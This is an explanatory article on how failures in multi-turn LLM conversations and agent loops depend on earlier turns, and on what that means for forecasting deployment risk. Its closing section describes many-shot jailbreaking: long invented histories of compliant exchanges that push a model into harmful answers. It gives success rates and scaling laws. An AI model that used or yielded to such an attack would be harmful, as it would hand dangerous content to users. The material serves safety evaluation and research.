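# Non-independent queries in multi-turn conversations and agent loops

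## What it means for queries to be independent

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given an input, it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the reply is complete. The same input can therefore produce a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next, so a developer who wants to know how safe a model is needs to know how often it fails. The tester decides what counts as a failure, such as a wrong answer, dangerous instructions, or a deleted file.

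Two queries are independent if the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of the other. Much of the arithmetic used to forecast results in a large deployment from a small test assumes independence. This is a reasonable approximation for unrelated questions from different people, but a poor one for a conversation, where the model sees the earlier exchanges, or an agent loop, where the model acts through software tools and reads the results before acting again.

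### From a small test to a large deployment

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions a day. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) illustrates what such testing can miss with a hypothetical chat model that usually refuses forbidden requests but tends to comply on a rare kind of prompt, which appears once in every hundred million. A developer who tries a million prompts will most likely never see one, but ten billion prompts from the public would include about a hundred.

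*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to forecast rare failures. A single reply to a query shows only whether the bad behaviour occurred that time, but the query has an underlying probability of producing it, which the paper calls its elicitation probability. This probability can be small without being zero. A query that the model refuses almost every time may still produce the behaviour once in several hundred attempts. To estimate the probability, a tester samples many replies to the same query and counts how many show the behaviour, or computes the probability of a particular harmful reply directly from the model.

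If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and each receives one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short.

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. Each factor is the chance that one query passes without incident, and multiplying the factors requires the queries to be independent. Even a tiny risk per query can become large over many queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

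The most dangerous queries in a large deployment are probably missing from the test, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate to them. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ increases. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score that one query in n should exceed. To estimate the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary queries from the observed distribution and the rare dangerous ones from the fitted line.

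The main experiment tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse forecasts. Across all test and deployment sizes, its forecast of the single most dangerous query was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. For aggregate risk, the average errors were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude. These forecasts are coarse, but without them a developer might see no failures in a test set and conclude that there is no risk. The method also underestimated the worst query less often than the bell curve did, 34% of the time compared with 72%.

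The forecasts by Jones and colleagues depend on two conditions, both stated in the paper. Test and deployment queries must come from the same distribution, and adversaries must be non-adaptive, meaning that they do not change their next attempt in response to the last reply. In the discussion section, Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may well adapt, and they leave the robustness of the forecasts to such shifts for later work.

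The accuracy figures don't show how much this matters, because the experiment's queries were independent by design. To compute the "actual" aggregate risk for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, Jones and colleagues drew queries with replacement from their pool and combined the elicitation probabilities, so no simulated user read a reply and tried again. The figures are good evidence that the tail of a fixed distribution can be extrapolated, but they don't tell us either way about conversations.

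Later work has mostly focused on the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word, and found that it under-predicted the highest risk for all eleven models they tried. This serious problem can arise even when every query is drawn independently, because the tail may depart from the line or deployment may contain a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, so fitting the tail better would not resolve the question of dependence. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst of n unseen queries, with all n drawn from a single distribution. Among the rare-event methods that *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists alongside the work of Jones and colleagues, some estimate risk over a distribution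 of inputs and others for one fixed prompt.

### How earlier turns reach the model

A turn is one input to the model and its reply or, in an agent loop, one step of action and observation. A conversation is a sequence of turns in which the model's input includes the earlier turns, and a trajectory is the full record of one agent run. The history is the part of the model's input that comes from earlier turns.

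Software engineers also use "independent" in a different sense, which can cause confusion. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a documentation page for developers, describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", meaning that the model carries nothing over from one request to the next by itself. For the model to "remember" a conversation, the application has to resend the earlier messages and replies with every new message, or ask OpenAI's servers to store them and add them to each new request. Because each request then includes a copy of what came before, the requests are statistically dependent even though the model processes each one separately.

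An agent loop does the same thing faster. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The program sends the model the user's request with instructions and a list of tools. The model either produces a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends both the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the user sees an answer. Bolin calls that whole process one turn, a broader use of the word than the one above. When the user writes back, the next prompt includes the entire record.

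A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a Codex conversation grows past a threshold, the program replaces the record with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Later queries then depend less on earlier turns but are still not independent of them, since an early mistake can survive in the list, perhaps without the details that would have exposed it.

### Four ways for outcomes to be linked

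The most direct link is that the history changes the model's reply. A chat model asked twice for a random digit may well avoid repeating its first answer. *B-score* (Vo, Taesiri and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by putting the same question to a model 30 times in fresh contexts and 30 times in a row within one conversation. GPT-4o chose the digit 7 about 70% of the time in fresh contexts, but only about 10% of the time within a conversation, where its choices were spread almost evenly over the ten digits. Because the wording of the question never changed, the shift must come from the model's own earlier answers. The size of the shift varied with the kind of question. On average, the top answer's share fell from 77% to 29% when the question asked for a random choice and from 68% to 39% on hard factual questions, but barely moved on easy factual ones. History therefore need not make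 a given outcome more likely to recur, and in the digit experiment it made 7 less likely.

The user is a separate source of dependence, because people choose their next message in light of the last reply. In Bolin's walk-through, a user asks for an architecture diagram, receives one, and complains that it "is missing the bike shed". The user would not have sent that message if the diagram had included a bike shed. Someone trying to extract forbidden content also adapts to the replies, rewording whatever the model has just refused. The aggregate-risk formula applies to a list of queries fixed before the first reply, but in a conversation the replies partly determine what the queries are and how many there are, since a satisfied user stops asking.

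Failures can also be linked when no reply affects another. Suppose someone doing their taxes asks eight questions about the same obscure deduction. If the model has the rule wrong, most of its answers will be wrong, and they would be just as wrong if eight strangers had each asked one question. Failures cluster here because of heterogeneity, the usual name for fixed differences in risk between topics, tasks or users. Heterogeneity is easy to mistake for an effect of conversation history, but clearing the conversation helps only when history is the cause.

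In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), Simhi, Barez and colleagues ran simulated conversations with three open-weight models and recorded whether each reply showed a given behaviour, such as a refusal. On one set of mostly unsafe requests, a refusal followed a refusal 90% of the time and followed a non-refusal about 33% of the time. If outcomes were independent, those two figures would be equal. Factual errors also persisted, but much more weakly. Simhi and colleagues interpret the pattern as the conversation history influencing later replies.

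Simhi and colleagues built their conversations by placing each question next to the one most similar to it. Two neighbouring requests about the same crime would probably both draw refusals, even from a model with no memory of earlier turns. When they shuffled the questions so that neighbours no longer shared a topic, the carryover weakened. The shared topic may have produced much of the apparent carryover, or earlier turns may affect answers mainly when they are related to the question. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that holds the question fixed and varies only what precedes it, as Vo and colleagues did.

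Queries in forecasting studies can also share topics. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 309 harmful requests in 25 paraphrases each, and its forecasting test randomly split these 7,725 queries into evaluation and deployment sets. If it split individual paraphrases rather than whole requests, as the description suggests, nearly every request had paraphrases in both sets. The deployment queries would then closely resemble the evaluation queries, and the forecast would look more accurate than it would on new requests.

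Finally, separate runs can share memory or messages. OpenAI's developer tools include a stored conversation object that an application can reuse "across sessions, devices, or jobs". A bookkeeping agent processing invoices on Monday might wrongly note in such a record that a certain supplier's prices include tax. On Tuesday, a different employee starts a new run, which reads the note and repeats the error. Someone counting runs might treat the two failures as two pieces of evidence about the model's reliability, even though the second is largely a copy of the first. A forecast that treats whole conversations as its units to avoid dependence between queries therefore also needs the conversations to be independent of each other.

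### Why fresh sampling does not restore independence

Turns in a conversation can have dependent outcomes even though the model draws its words at random at every turn. The random draw at turn five has nothing to do with the draw at turn one, but it comes from probabilities that the history has already shifted.

Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one white ball. After each random draw, the ball is returned with another of the same colour. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. The second is red with probability 2/3 if the first was red, and 1/3 if it was white. Every draw is fair, because each ball in the urn is equally likely to be picked, but the draws are not independent, and the colours tend to come in runs. If the drawn ball is instead returned with one of the opposite colour, the colours tend to alternate, roughly as GPT-4o's digits did.

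The chance that a model fails both turn one and turn two equals the chance that it fails turn one, multiplied by the chance that it fails turn two given a history that contains the first failure. Multiplying two failure rates measured with an empty history gives the right answer only if that history makes no difference. Removing sampling randomness does not restore independence. When Simhi and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next token, the outcomes still clustered.

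One could object that the whole input, including the history, should count as the query. Its elicitation probability is then well defined, and if a tester fixes one history and samples a thousand replies to it, those replies are independent given that history. OpenAI now does something close to this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) takes real conversations with an earlier model, keeps everything up to a chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. These realistic histories are a large improvement on isolated test questions.

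The redefinition can't make successive inputs into separate draws. The input at turn six contains the input at turn five and the model's reply to it, so a model that behaves differently will face different inputs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a "single-turn approximation" that may miss how user and model adapt to each other. They add that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, and they estimate that using histories from the older model introduced an error of at most about 2.5-fold in any category they tracked. This is evidence that the missing adaptation may be a modest problem in ordinary chat. However, it concerns failures per 100,000 turns, which is a different quantity from the share of conversations with at least one failure. For example, asking GPT-4o for a digit thirty times would yield about 21 sevens if each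 request started a new conversation and about three if all the requests were in one conversation, but practically every batch of either kind would contain at least one seven.

The chance of at least one failure in a conversation is one minus the product of (1 − hazard) over all turns, where a turn's hazard is the probability that it fails given that no earlier turn has. A test with an empty history measures the hazard for the first turn only.

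## How per-turn failure rates combine into per-conversation rates

A three-turn conversation gets through without a failure if turn one passes, turn two passes after a clean turn one, and turn three passes after two clean turns. If the hazards at those turns are 1%, 2% and 4%, the chance of all this is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96, or about 93%, so about 7% of such conversations contain a failure. The same reasoning lies behind the product of hazards given above. For T turns, the chance of no failure at all is

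S(T) = ∏(1 − hₜ),

where hₜ is the hazard at turn t. This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly under any kind of dependence between turns, because each hazard is already a probability given that the earlier turns passed.

Statisticians have long used this formula for waiting times, such as a patient's time to relapse. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies it to conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer up to eight times, and the failure is the first reply that abandons that answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) give the same formula for the steps of an agent run.

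If the turns are independent, passing the earlier turns doesn't change the chance of failing a later one, so each hazard equals its turn's unconditional failure rate. If every turn is also as risky as the first, each hazard equals the single-turn failure rate p, and the formula simplifies to S(T) = (1 − p)ᵀ. Wang and colleagues point out that, under these conditions, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than an even chance of a flawless run by step 69. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the length of task a model can complete half the time. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from 69 steps to 693. They present this as an illustration and state that it assumes a constant, independent error rate and no self-correction.

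The short formula holds even without independence, as long as each turn has probability p of failing when no earlier turn has failed. How the model behaves after the first failure doesn't affect the result.

### Failing turns and failing conversations

The number of turns that fail and the number of conversations that contain a failure depend on different probabilities.

Let pₜ be the share of all conversations that fail at turn t, whatever happened earlier. The number of failing turns in a conversation is a sum with one term per turn, equal to 1 if the turn fails and 0 if it passes. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on each other, so the expected number of failing turns is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T. If the average per-turn failure rate is 1% and conversations last 50 turns, there are 0.5 failures per conversation on average, whether the failures are spread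 out or clustered.

Failures caused by earlier failures don't change the per-conversation rate, however, because every factor in the chain rule describes a turn that follows only clean turns. Suppose two models have identical hazards, but after its first failure, one goes back to normal and the other fails at every remaining turn. The second produces far more failing turns, but the same share of each model's conversations contains a failure.

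A short equation connects the two quantities. At turn t, a share S(t − 1) of conversations is still clean and fails at the hazard rate hₜ. The rest have already failed at least once, and fail again at some other rate gₜ. Therefore

pₜ = S(t − 1) × hₜ + (1 − S(t − 1)) × gₜ.

When one error makes later errors more likely, gₜ is larger than hₜ, so the average per-turn rate exceeds the hazard. A developer who computes a failure rate from all the turns in a log of long conversations will therefore get a value too high to use as p in (1 − p)ᵀ.

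Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total over many turns and edited the record of earlier answers so that it contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record held, the less accurate ordinary models were at turn 100, an effect called self-conditioning. But a conversation fails at its first error, so the per-conversation rate depends on the condition in which the record held no errors. In that condition, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so their hazard (the chance of failing at a turn given no earlier failure) rises with length. Models with over 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. For those models, on that task, self-conditioning mostly adds failing turns to conversations that have already failed.

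All of this depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Suppose an agent misreads an address at step 4 and ships a parcel to the wrong house at step 30. If only the shipment counts, steps 4 to 29 are recorded as free of failures even though they contain the misreading, which raises the hazard.

### How far apart the two rates can be

The per-turn rates alone confine the per-conversation rate to a range:

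max pₜ ≤ P(any failure) ≤ min(1, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T).

The lower bound holds because every conversation that fails at the riskiest turn counts as failed. The upper bound holds because every failed conversation has at least one failing turn, so there can't be more failed conversations than failing turns.

With a 1% failure rate at each of 50 turns, the per-conversation failure rate can range from 1% to 50%. In 1,000 such conversations, 500 of the 50,000 turns fail. The per-conversation rate is 1% if ten conversations fail at every turn, and 50% if each failure occurs in a different conversation. If failures are independent, the rate is 39.5%, which is fairly close to the upper bound because rare independent failures seldom occur in the same conversation.

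Where the per-conversation rate falls within the range depends on the average number of failures in a failed conversation. The rate equals the expected number of failures per conversation divided by that average. With 0.5 expected failures per conversation, if failures are independent, the average is about 1.27 and the rate is about 39%. If the average were five, the rate would be 10%.

### Two causes that give the same rates

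Failures could cluster, about five to each affected conversation, because each one makes the next more likely. Suppose a turn fails 0.2% of the time after a success and 80.2% of the time after a failure. This is a two-state Markov chain, because only the latest outcome affects the next one. If 1% of conversations fail at turn one, the failure rate at turn two is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 80.2% = 1%, and it stays at 1% for every later turn. A 50-turn conversation has no failures if the first turn succeeds and the next 49 do too, each following a success, so S(50) = 0.99 × 0.998⁴⁹, or about 90%. About 10% of conversations therefore contain a failure, roughly a quarter of the figure under independence.

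If the empty history at the start of the chain carries the same 0.2% risk as any other clean history, the per-conversation rate changes only slightly, to 9.5%. A single-turn test would then measure 0.2%, and the short formula would forecast the per-conversation rate exactly from that figure. The average rate in the logs would be 0.92%, from which the same formula would forecast 37%.

Failures could also cluster because some conversations are risky from the start. Suppose that a tenth of conversations have a 10% risk of failure at every turn, the rest have none, and turns within each conversation are independent. The average per-turn rate is again 1%. Nearly all the risky conversations fail at least once in 50 turns, so the per-conversation rate is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), or 9.9%.

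Both systems have a 1% average per-turn failure rate, a per-conversation rate of about 10%, and about five failures in each failed conversation. But wiping the history after each failure would lower the first system's per-turn rate to about 0.2% and leave the second system's unchanged. We therefore can't determine from these figures whether clustering comes from history dependence or from heterogeneity.

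The order of the failures helps tell these two models apart. In the Markov chain, failures come in unbroken runs, and first failures are about as common late in the conversation as early. In the mixture, failures are scattered, and the first one usually comes within seven turns. The mixture's hazard falls from 1% at turn one to about 0.15% at turn 20 because the risky conversations fail early and the harmless ones remain, even though no individual conversation gets safer. However, if difficulty also varied within a conversation, failures could cluster as they do in the chain. Five hard questions in a row would produce a run of failures even if earlier turns had no effect on later ones.

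Two different causes can produce exactly the same pattern of results. In the urn described earlier, each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, so past draws change the odds of later ones. A coin produces the same pattern if its bias is picked at random, with every value from "never red" to "always red" equally likely, and then stays fixed, even though its past flips have no effect on later ones. The urn gives two reds with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A coin with bias b gives two reds with probability b², which also averages 1/3 over all biases. The urn and the coin give the same probability for every sequence of every length, so nobody could tell from recorded results, however many there were, which of the two produced them.

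Changing the history can distinguish the urn from the coin. Removing the extra ball after the first red returns the chance of red on the next draw to 1/2, whereas crossing out the first toss in the coin's record doesn't change the coin. Vo and colleagues apply this test to language models in their digit experiment, as do Sinha and colleagues by editing running totals.

### How task difficulty can look like an effect of history

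Heterogeneity is a large part of what agent logs contain. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that watch an agent and try to predict whether its run will fail. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

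In data from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the same agent tried two software tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the run and reports only its task's failure rate scores 0.90 over the 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same number. Across a whole benchmark, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks. More than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the overall score were between runs that differed in task or model. When they compared only runs of the same task by the same model, monitors that read the early part of the run scored between 0.50 and 0.55, although the signal improved later in the run.

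A finding such as "runs with an early error usually go on to fail" could therefore come entirely from hard tasks, which produce both the early errors and the eventual failures. Comparing repeated runs of one task removes that explanation. Lee (2026) does this in *Capable but Unreliable*, checking whether an agent's tool calls stay on the path shared by the task's successful runs. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too. Lee reads this as a self-reinforcing cause of failure, and Wang and colleagues also count it as support for a causal claim.

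Lee's result makes history dependence more plausible, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that edits the history. Runs of one task can still differ in ways that last for several steps. An agent that chooses an unusual but workable plan will make several unusual calls in a row because the plan requires them, and deleting the first call from its history might not change the rest. An agent can also go off-path without failing. The result doesn't show how much of the 22.7 points would remain after an intervention.

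Whatever its cause, clustering also makes 50 turns from one conversation less informative than 50 turns from separate conversations. Analysts can account for this with clustered standard errors.

### Whether correlated errors help or hurt

The Markov chain and the mixture both produce fewer failed conversations than independence predicts from their average per-turn failure rate. An appendix to *Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims the opposite, that positively correlated errors push the chance of a flawless run of T steps below (1 − ε)ᵀ, where ε is the error rate per step, and that this effect accelerates as runs get longer. The appendix correctly notes that correlation widens the spread in the number of failed steps, but a wider spread around the same average can mean more runs with no failures as well as more runs with many.

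A simple example from Lin and colleagues is enough to refute the general claim. One fair coin decides both steps of a two-step run, so that both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Half of all runs are flawless. Independence would predict a quarter, and the formula in *Beyond pass@1* allows at most 29%. For any two steps with success rates s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

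s₁s₂ + ρ√(s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂)),

so a positive correlation always helps. A negative correlation hurts. If step one succeeds on heads and step two on tails, each still works half the time but no run ever succeeds.

With three or more steps, correlations between pairs of steps no longer determine whether a run is more or less likely to be flawless than independence predicts. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 24 fail at step one only, 24 at step two only, 24 at step three only, and 26 at all three. Each step fails half the time, and each pair of steps fails together in 26 runs, slightly more than the 25 that independence predicts. But only two runs are flawless, compared with the 12 or 13 that independence predicts. The relevant correlation is between succeeding at a step and having had no earlier failures. Lin and colleagues show that if this correlation is never negative, multiplying the success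 rates of the individual steps can't overstate the chance of a flawless run.

Lin and colleagues checked the direction of the effect on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks and every step has a definite label. For both models tested, an agent with no failures so far was more likely to succeed at the next step, and the product of the step success rates underestimated the chance of a run without failures at every length beyond a few steps. The effect was much harder to find in chains of ordinary questions, where only one of four conditions showed a small positive correlation. Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the product's error, but it is of little use for long runs because, in a typical 20-step case, a correlation of about 0.13 pushes the limit above 100%.

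*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. It tests 19 models on workflows that chain up to 20 tasks in a simulated web service. Each task is also tested separately, and multiplying those pass rates gives a forecast for the whole chain. The forecast and the actual pass rate were both about 84% for two tasks, but for twenty the forecast was 41% and the actual rate was 74%. Wan and colleagues made the forecast separately for each model and each simulated world, so differences between models or worlds don't explain the gap.

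The grading of the chains explains part of the gap. The grader checks the final answer and the earlier results that later tasks rely on, but not everything it would check if each task stood alone, so a run can pass despite an error that would fail the separate test. Wan and colleagues name this as one cause of the gap and correlated competence within a session as another, but they don't estimate how much each contributes. The 74% also excludes two worlds whose 20-task chains no model passed, and including them lowers it to 61%. The benchmark is good evidence against multiplying separate pass rates, but we can't infer much from it about how strongly one step affects the next.

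Long tasks may still go worse than single-step tests suggest, as *Beyond pass@1* claims. By the chain rule, this requires the hazard at some later steps to be higher than the single-step rate.

### When the hazard rises

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% at turn one and grows by about 15% per turn, so that it doubles every five turns and reaches 5.6% by turn 30. After ten turns, about 2% of conversations contain a failure, compared with 1% if the hazard had stayed constant. After twenty turns the figures are about 10% and 2%, and after thirty they are 35% and 3%. A forecast that applies the turn-one hazard to every turn is therefore nearly twelve times too low for a thirty-turn conversation.

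A short test would probably miss this. In 100 conversations of ten turns, the tester would expect two failures instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Longer tests are also limited, because only conversations that reach turn 25 without a failure can be used to estimate the hazard there. Real hazards may not follow such a simple rule, so researchers often fit a flexible curve, such as the Weibull, to the turns they can observe.

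The outcomes in this example may be independent. If the risk grows only because the input gets longer, a failure at turn 8 does not change the probability of one at turn 9, and multiplying the success rates of the individual turns gives the correct success rate for the conversation. The forecast is wrong because it applies the first turn's rate to all thirty. Earlier turns can raise the risk of later ones without making failures cluster.

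Hidden errors can also make the hazard rise. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, 3% of clean runs become contaminated and 5% of contaminated runs fail. A test of the first step would find no failures, because a run must be contaminated before it can fail. The hazard then climbs towards 3% per step, and only about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also repairs 25% of contaminated runs at each step, the hazard levels off below 0.5% and about six in ten runs survive 100 steps.

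Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, but their study of 95 failed runs by teams of agents is consistent with long contamination. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains no successful runs, we can't use it to estimate how often a contaminated run recovers.

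Risk can grow within each conversation while the average hazard across conversations stays flat. Riskier conversations fail early, and the safer ones left behind lower the average, which can offset the growth. A flat hazard in pooled data therefore doesn't show that history has no effect.

If conversations differ in per-turn risk but each one's risk stays constant, applying the average risk to all of them can overestimate the share that contain a failure, but never underestimate it. A conversation with per-turn risk r gets through T turns without a failure with probability (1 − r)ᵀ. As r increases, this curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so its average over a mix of high and low risks is at least as high as its value at the average risk.

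The table shows the direction of the error that each kind of dependence, on its own, causes in the forecast 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the single-turn failure rate. It assumes that the test contains the same mix of conversations as deployment.

| Kind of dependence | Hazard while no turn has failed | Forecast of the per-conversation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A failure makes further failures likelier, but clean turns change nothing | Stays at the single-turn rate | Correct, though the number of failing turns is higher than T × p |
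| Some conversations are riskier than others throughout | Falls as the risky ones fail | Too high |
| Each clean turn makes the next one safer | Falls | Too high |
| Later steps repair errors that the single-turn test counts as failures | Stays below the single-turn rate | Too high |
| Risk grows with the length of the history | Rises | Too low |
| Hidden errors build up before anything counts as a failure | Rises | Too low |
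| A user rewords refused requests, and the rewording helps | Rises | Too low |

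## Experiments that fill the history with examples

Changing the history can separate an effect of earlier turns from a fixed difference between conversations. The most drastic change is to invent the whole history, which a developer can do through a model's programming interface (API) by writing the model's turns as well as the user's. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) placed up to several hundred invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before a request that the model would normally refuse. This technique, called many-shot prompting, puts many example exchanges, or "shots", in one prompt so that the model continues their pattern.

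A model with no training in refusing harmful requests wrote the examples. Anil and colleagues shuffled them, formatted them as a dialogue, added the target question and sent everything as a single query. They kept the same target questions as they lengthened the dialogue, so a rise in harmful replies can't come from a change in the questions. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave harmful replies to four categories of request.

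| Examples in the history | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violence and hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% | 28.9% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% | 39.1% |

A tester who stopped at eight examples would have seen almost no effect, but for deception, the rate at 205 examples is more than 180 times the rate at one.

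GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B showed the same effect as Claude. On yes/no questions from a test for psychopathic traits, they gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time after about 128 examples. Part of the team then repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on Claude 2.0 for 31% of requests, compared with 2% for the best other attack in the benchmark's published results for that model.

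### A power law in the number of examples

When harmful replies are very rare, counting them says little about whether the risk is rising. Anil and colleagues therefore also took harmful answers that already existed and computed the probability that the model would produce them. They report the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero for a certain answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Its average over many questions followed

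−E[log P(harmful reply after n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly that level falls as examples are added, and K sets the floor. If K is above zero, the typical probability approaches e^(−K) instead of 1 as the number of examples grows. If K is zero, the formula is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

For a one-word answer such as "yes", the probability is exp(−NLL), where NLL is the negative log-likelihood. The next table gives this probability for C = 8, α = 1 and K = 0, which are illustrative values not fitted to any model.

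| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 60.7% |
| 32 | 0.25 | 77.9% |
| 128 | 0.06 | 93.9% |

Each time the number of examples doubles, the negative log-likelihood halves and the probability rises to its square root. The question, the model and the sampling method are the same in every row. If the formula describes an average over many questions, these probabilities are geometric means, and the actual share of harmful answers is at least as high.

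The conversion doesn't work for long answers. Their negative log-likelihood is a sum over every word fragment, and it was several hundred for the requests in the first table. A value of 400 means a probability of about 10^(−174) for that exact wording, even if the model would readily write some other harmful answer. For free text, the power law describes a trend, and the failure rate has to be measured by counting replies. The formula also fails for an empty history, where it gives a probability of zero. An appendix to the paper replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This gives a finite value when n is zero and fits the psychopathy test well even for small n.

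Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of harmless questions covering logic, trivia and common sense. They take this as some evidence that many-shot attacks work through ordinary in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. If so, a developer can't easily remove the weakness without also damaging in-context learning, which users want.

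Larger models might then be more vulnerable, since they tend to learn better from examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer examples. The evidence from harmless tasks is less uniform. In an older family of models, a formula in which size changes only the floor, not the exponent, fitted well on a set of trivia-like questions and a set of school mathematics problems.

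### What training and warnings changed

Safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start, but each further example still raised their probability at about the same pace. In the formula, C went up and α did not go down. This held for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good replies, and for reinforcement learning, which rewards them. It also held when Anil and colleagues trained directly on the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples.

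Continuing with the illustrative numbers, suppose training doubles C from 8 to 16. The probability of failure after one example falls nearly 3,000-fold, from 0.03% to about 0.00001%, but the number of examples needed for a 50% chance of failure only rises from about 12 to about 23. A developer who forecast safety from tests with very short histories would therefore expect an enormous improvement that a user with a long history would hardly notice.

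One of two changes to the prompt worked better. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on an undefended model. Putting 20 refusals before the examples reduced this only to 54%, but putting a warning about possible trickery before the prompt and a short reminder after it reduced it to 2%. However, Anil and colleagues did not rewrite the attack prompts to get around the warning, and they leave it to later work to measure how many harmless requests such a warning would interfere with.

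### Guessing what kind of text this is

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of text it is continuing. Its training data contain some dialogues where the assistant refuses dangerous requests and others where the assistant answers every request. A prompt with no examples looks like the first kind, but each compliant exchange in the prompt is evidence for the second.

By Bayes' rule, after n examples, the odds that the text is the compliant kind equal the starting odds multiplied by one factor per example. Each factor is how much more likely that example is in the compliant kind of text than in the other kind. If the starting odds are 1 to 10,000 and each factor is 2, the odds after five examples are 32 to 10,000, a probability of 0.3%. The probability is 9% after ten examples, 77% after fifteen, and 99% after twenty. It follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first.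 If safety training lowers the starting odds tenfold, an attacker needs only three or four more examples to reach the same probability.

Estimating a coin's bias in this way doesn't affect the next toss, but a language model's next reply is sampled from its own prediction, so the prediction affects how the text continues.

The simplest version of the account, in which every example multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by the same factor, fits the measured rates poorly. For deception, going from 16 to 32 examples raised the odds from about 0.06 to 0.22, a factor of 3.6. With equal weighting, the next 32 examples would multiply the odds by 3.6 squared, giving a failure rate of about 75% at 64 examples. Claude 2.0's rate was 37%. Some of the shortfall may arise because questions differ in how many examples they need before they draw a harmful reply, which makes the average rate rise more gently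 than the rate for any one question. But the power law is also evidence against equal weighting. If each example doubled the odds, the negative log-likelihood would halve with each additional example once the odds were high. Under a power law with α = 1, it halves only when the number of examples doubles.

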